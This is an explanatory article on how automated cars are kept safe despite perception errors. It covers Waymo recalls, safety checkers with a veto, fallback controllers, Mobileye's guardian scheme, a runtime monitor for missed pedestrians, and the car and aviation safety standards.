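Extra sensors cannot help if the software detects an object but assesses it incorrectly. In May 2024, an empty Waymo taxi hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. Waymo recalled 672 cars the following month. According to its recall report, the software had given the pole a low damage score, which measures how much harm hitting an object would do. The map also showed no hard edge between the pole and the part of the alley where the car could drive.

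The software must have detected the pole to score it, so another sensor would only have confirmed that detection. Waymo corrected the scoring and added the missing edge to the map.

In May 2025, Waymo reported a recall of about 1,200 cars whose software could let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. In December 2025, it recalled more than 3,000 cars that could drive past a school bus while children were getting on or off. Some of these cars had slowed down or stopped for the bus. In those cases, the mistake was in deciding when to move again, so a vote among sensors about whether a bus was there would not have prevented it.

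### A simple checker with a veto

An automated car can use a simple monitor much as an engine controller does. A complex planner generates a path, and the monitor rejects any path that breaks a safety rule.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a set of such rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, for calculating safe distances from other road users. For example, the rules might assume that a pedestrian who is standing still could accelerate towards the car's path for half a second at 2 metres per second squared and then slow down at the same rate. The pedestrian would cover 50 centimetres, so the car must be able to stay at least that far away.

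Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that no collisions would occur if all road users followed the rules. But the proof concerns actual positions and speeds, while the checker has only the perception system's estimates. If that system misses a pedestrian, the checker will accept a path straight through them. The researchers list sensing mistakes among the remaining causes of accidents.

A checker with its own perception system would be more independent, but it would have to solve much the same problem as the main system and might no longer be simple enough to verify thoroughly. *Certified Control* argues that conventional safety monitors are insufficient for self-driving cars and proposes a compromise. The main controller interprets the sensor data, then sends the monitor a certificate containing evidence that the proposed action is safe. The monitor only has to check that evidence.

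To show that a lane is clear, the certificate could contain lidar readings spaced too closely for a car-sized obstacle to fit between them. This protects against a controller that misinterprets good data, because the controller could not easily assemble convincing evidence that an occupied lane is empty. The method does not protect against incorrect lidar readings. The researchers tested it on obstacle detection and lane following, in simulation and on a small racing car.

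### Switching to a fallback

When a checker rejects a plan, the car can switch to a simpler controller that only has to bring it to a stop. Engineers can verify this controller more easily, but the switch must happen while stopping is still possible. At 72 km/h, a car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 43 metres to stop. If the checker detects the problem when an obstacle is 40 metres away, the car will still hit it, though at a much lower speed.

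This arrangement assumes that the checker detects the danger in time, that the fallback has working sensors and brakes, and that stopping is safe. It can also make a car stop so often that the car is of little use. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) stated that no architecture for keeping such cars both safe and available in complex conditions was yet widely accepted.

Mobileye's scheme has three parts, which Mobileye calls the primary, the guardian and the fallback. It deals with choices that have more than two possible answers, for which a majority may not exist. Suppose three systems estimate where a lane goes, and their answers are left, right and straight ahead, so no two agree. Mobileye's scheme works like this:

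1. The primary estimates where the lane goes.
2. The fallback makes its own estimate.
3. The guardian checks whether the primary's estimate is valid, without having to produce one itself.
4. If the guardian accepts the primary's estimate, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the fallback's.

For a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to brake, this gives the same result as a majority vote. Suppose the camera is the primary and the radar is the guardian. If they agree, their shared output is used, and if they disagree, the lidar's output must match one of them, so that output is used.

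For other choices, the scheme is about as reliable as a majority vote. The car makes a wrong choice if the primary makes an error and the guardian accepts it, or if the guardian rejects the primary, rightly or wrongly, and the fallback makes an error. In each case, at least two of the three parts have failed. If each part fails independently once in a thousand decisions, the car makes a wrong choice about three times in a million, the same as with three voting channels.

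Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz's theorem also requires the failures to be independent. If faded lane markings mislead both the primary and the guardian, the guardian may approve the wrong lane. The fallback is another weak point because nothing checks its output before the car uses it.

### A monitor that predicts missed people

A runtime monitor can estimate whether the perception system is likely to be wrong about the current image, instead of checking the car's planned path. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built one for the YOLOv8 detector. The monitor compares the detector's internal data with a description of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision model. It converts each into a list of 64 numbers and measures how closely the lists match. The researchers trained it on photographs for which they knew whether the detector had found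 every person, so that a poor match would mean the detector had probably missed someone.

The monitor was set to reject about 5% of the photographs in which the detector had found everyone. The detector found 64.3% of the people in the full test set and 84.5% of those in the photographs the monitor accepted. The next best method reached 69.1%.

The percentage rose because the monitor removed many of the images in which the detector had missed someone, not because the detector found more people. These figures imply that the rejected images contained at least 24% of all the people in the test, and a car would still have to avoid those people.

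The monitor is still useful because it turns many unnoticed misses into warnings. The detector alone missed 35.7% of the people and gave no warning. With the monitor, at most about 12% of all the people were missed in images that the monitor accepted.

The improvement was much smaller in bad weather. On images with rain, snow or fog, the monitor raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six kinds of unfamiliar image, including weather, drawings and tattoos, the average share rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The monitor and the detector also use the same photograph, so a dirty lens could degrade both.

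A car has to keep driving until it can stop, so it cannot just set a rejected image aside as a photo-sorting program can. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that a rejection could trigger a fallback manoeuvre or a request for help from a human operator. They do not report what share of all images the monitor rejected. At ten images a second, rejecting 5% of good images would cause a false alarm every two seconds on average, so the car could not brake hard each time.

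The car could wait for several rejections in a row, as flight computers do before removing a sensor. Five rejections would take half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels seven metres. But successive images are similar, so false alarms would often come in long runs, and waiting would remove only some of them. The monitor also has to run a second large vision model, which adds computation and delay. Checking only some of the images would reduce the computation but could delay the warning.

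### What the standards require

Two car safety standards cover sensor problems. Possenti and colleagues explain that a damaged lens or a calibration error counts as a fault under ISO 26262, while fog is a triggering condition under ISO 21448. Faults and weather can also combine, for example when moisture enters through a cracked lens and condenses inside. Engineers who analyse them separately could overlook such combinations.

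ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to look for weaknesses in perception and the conditions that expose them. They must test known hazardous situations, search for unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also keep looking for new hazards once the cars are on the road.

A low average failure rate may not be enough to make the risk acceptable. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) argue in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* that an automated car should go at least as long between failures as human drivers do and must also avoid unreasonable risks. A car could match the human average and still behave recklessly in some situations.

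ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for machine learning, covering the safety requirements for a model, the data used to train and test it, and the evidence that it is safe enough. Companies can have products inspected against these standards, and NVIDIA runs a laboratory accredited to do so. A manufacturer that splits a safety requirement between two perception channels under ISO 26262 must also carry out the dependent-failure analysis that applies to other car electronics.

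In aviation, EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning asks applicants to define the conditions in which a model may operate, monitor whether its inputs stay within them, and include the model's errors in the safety assessment. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, not fully autonomous aircraft. EASA's general rules for large aeroplanes also require that no single failure be catastrophic, so an applicant who relies on two perception channels has to look for causes that could make both fail.

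None of these documents sets a maximum correlation between the errors of two perception channels. Each manufacturer has to justify its own figure.
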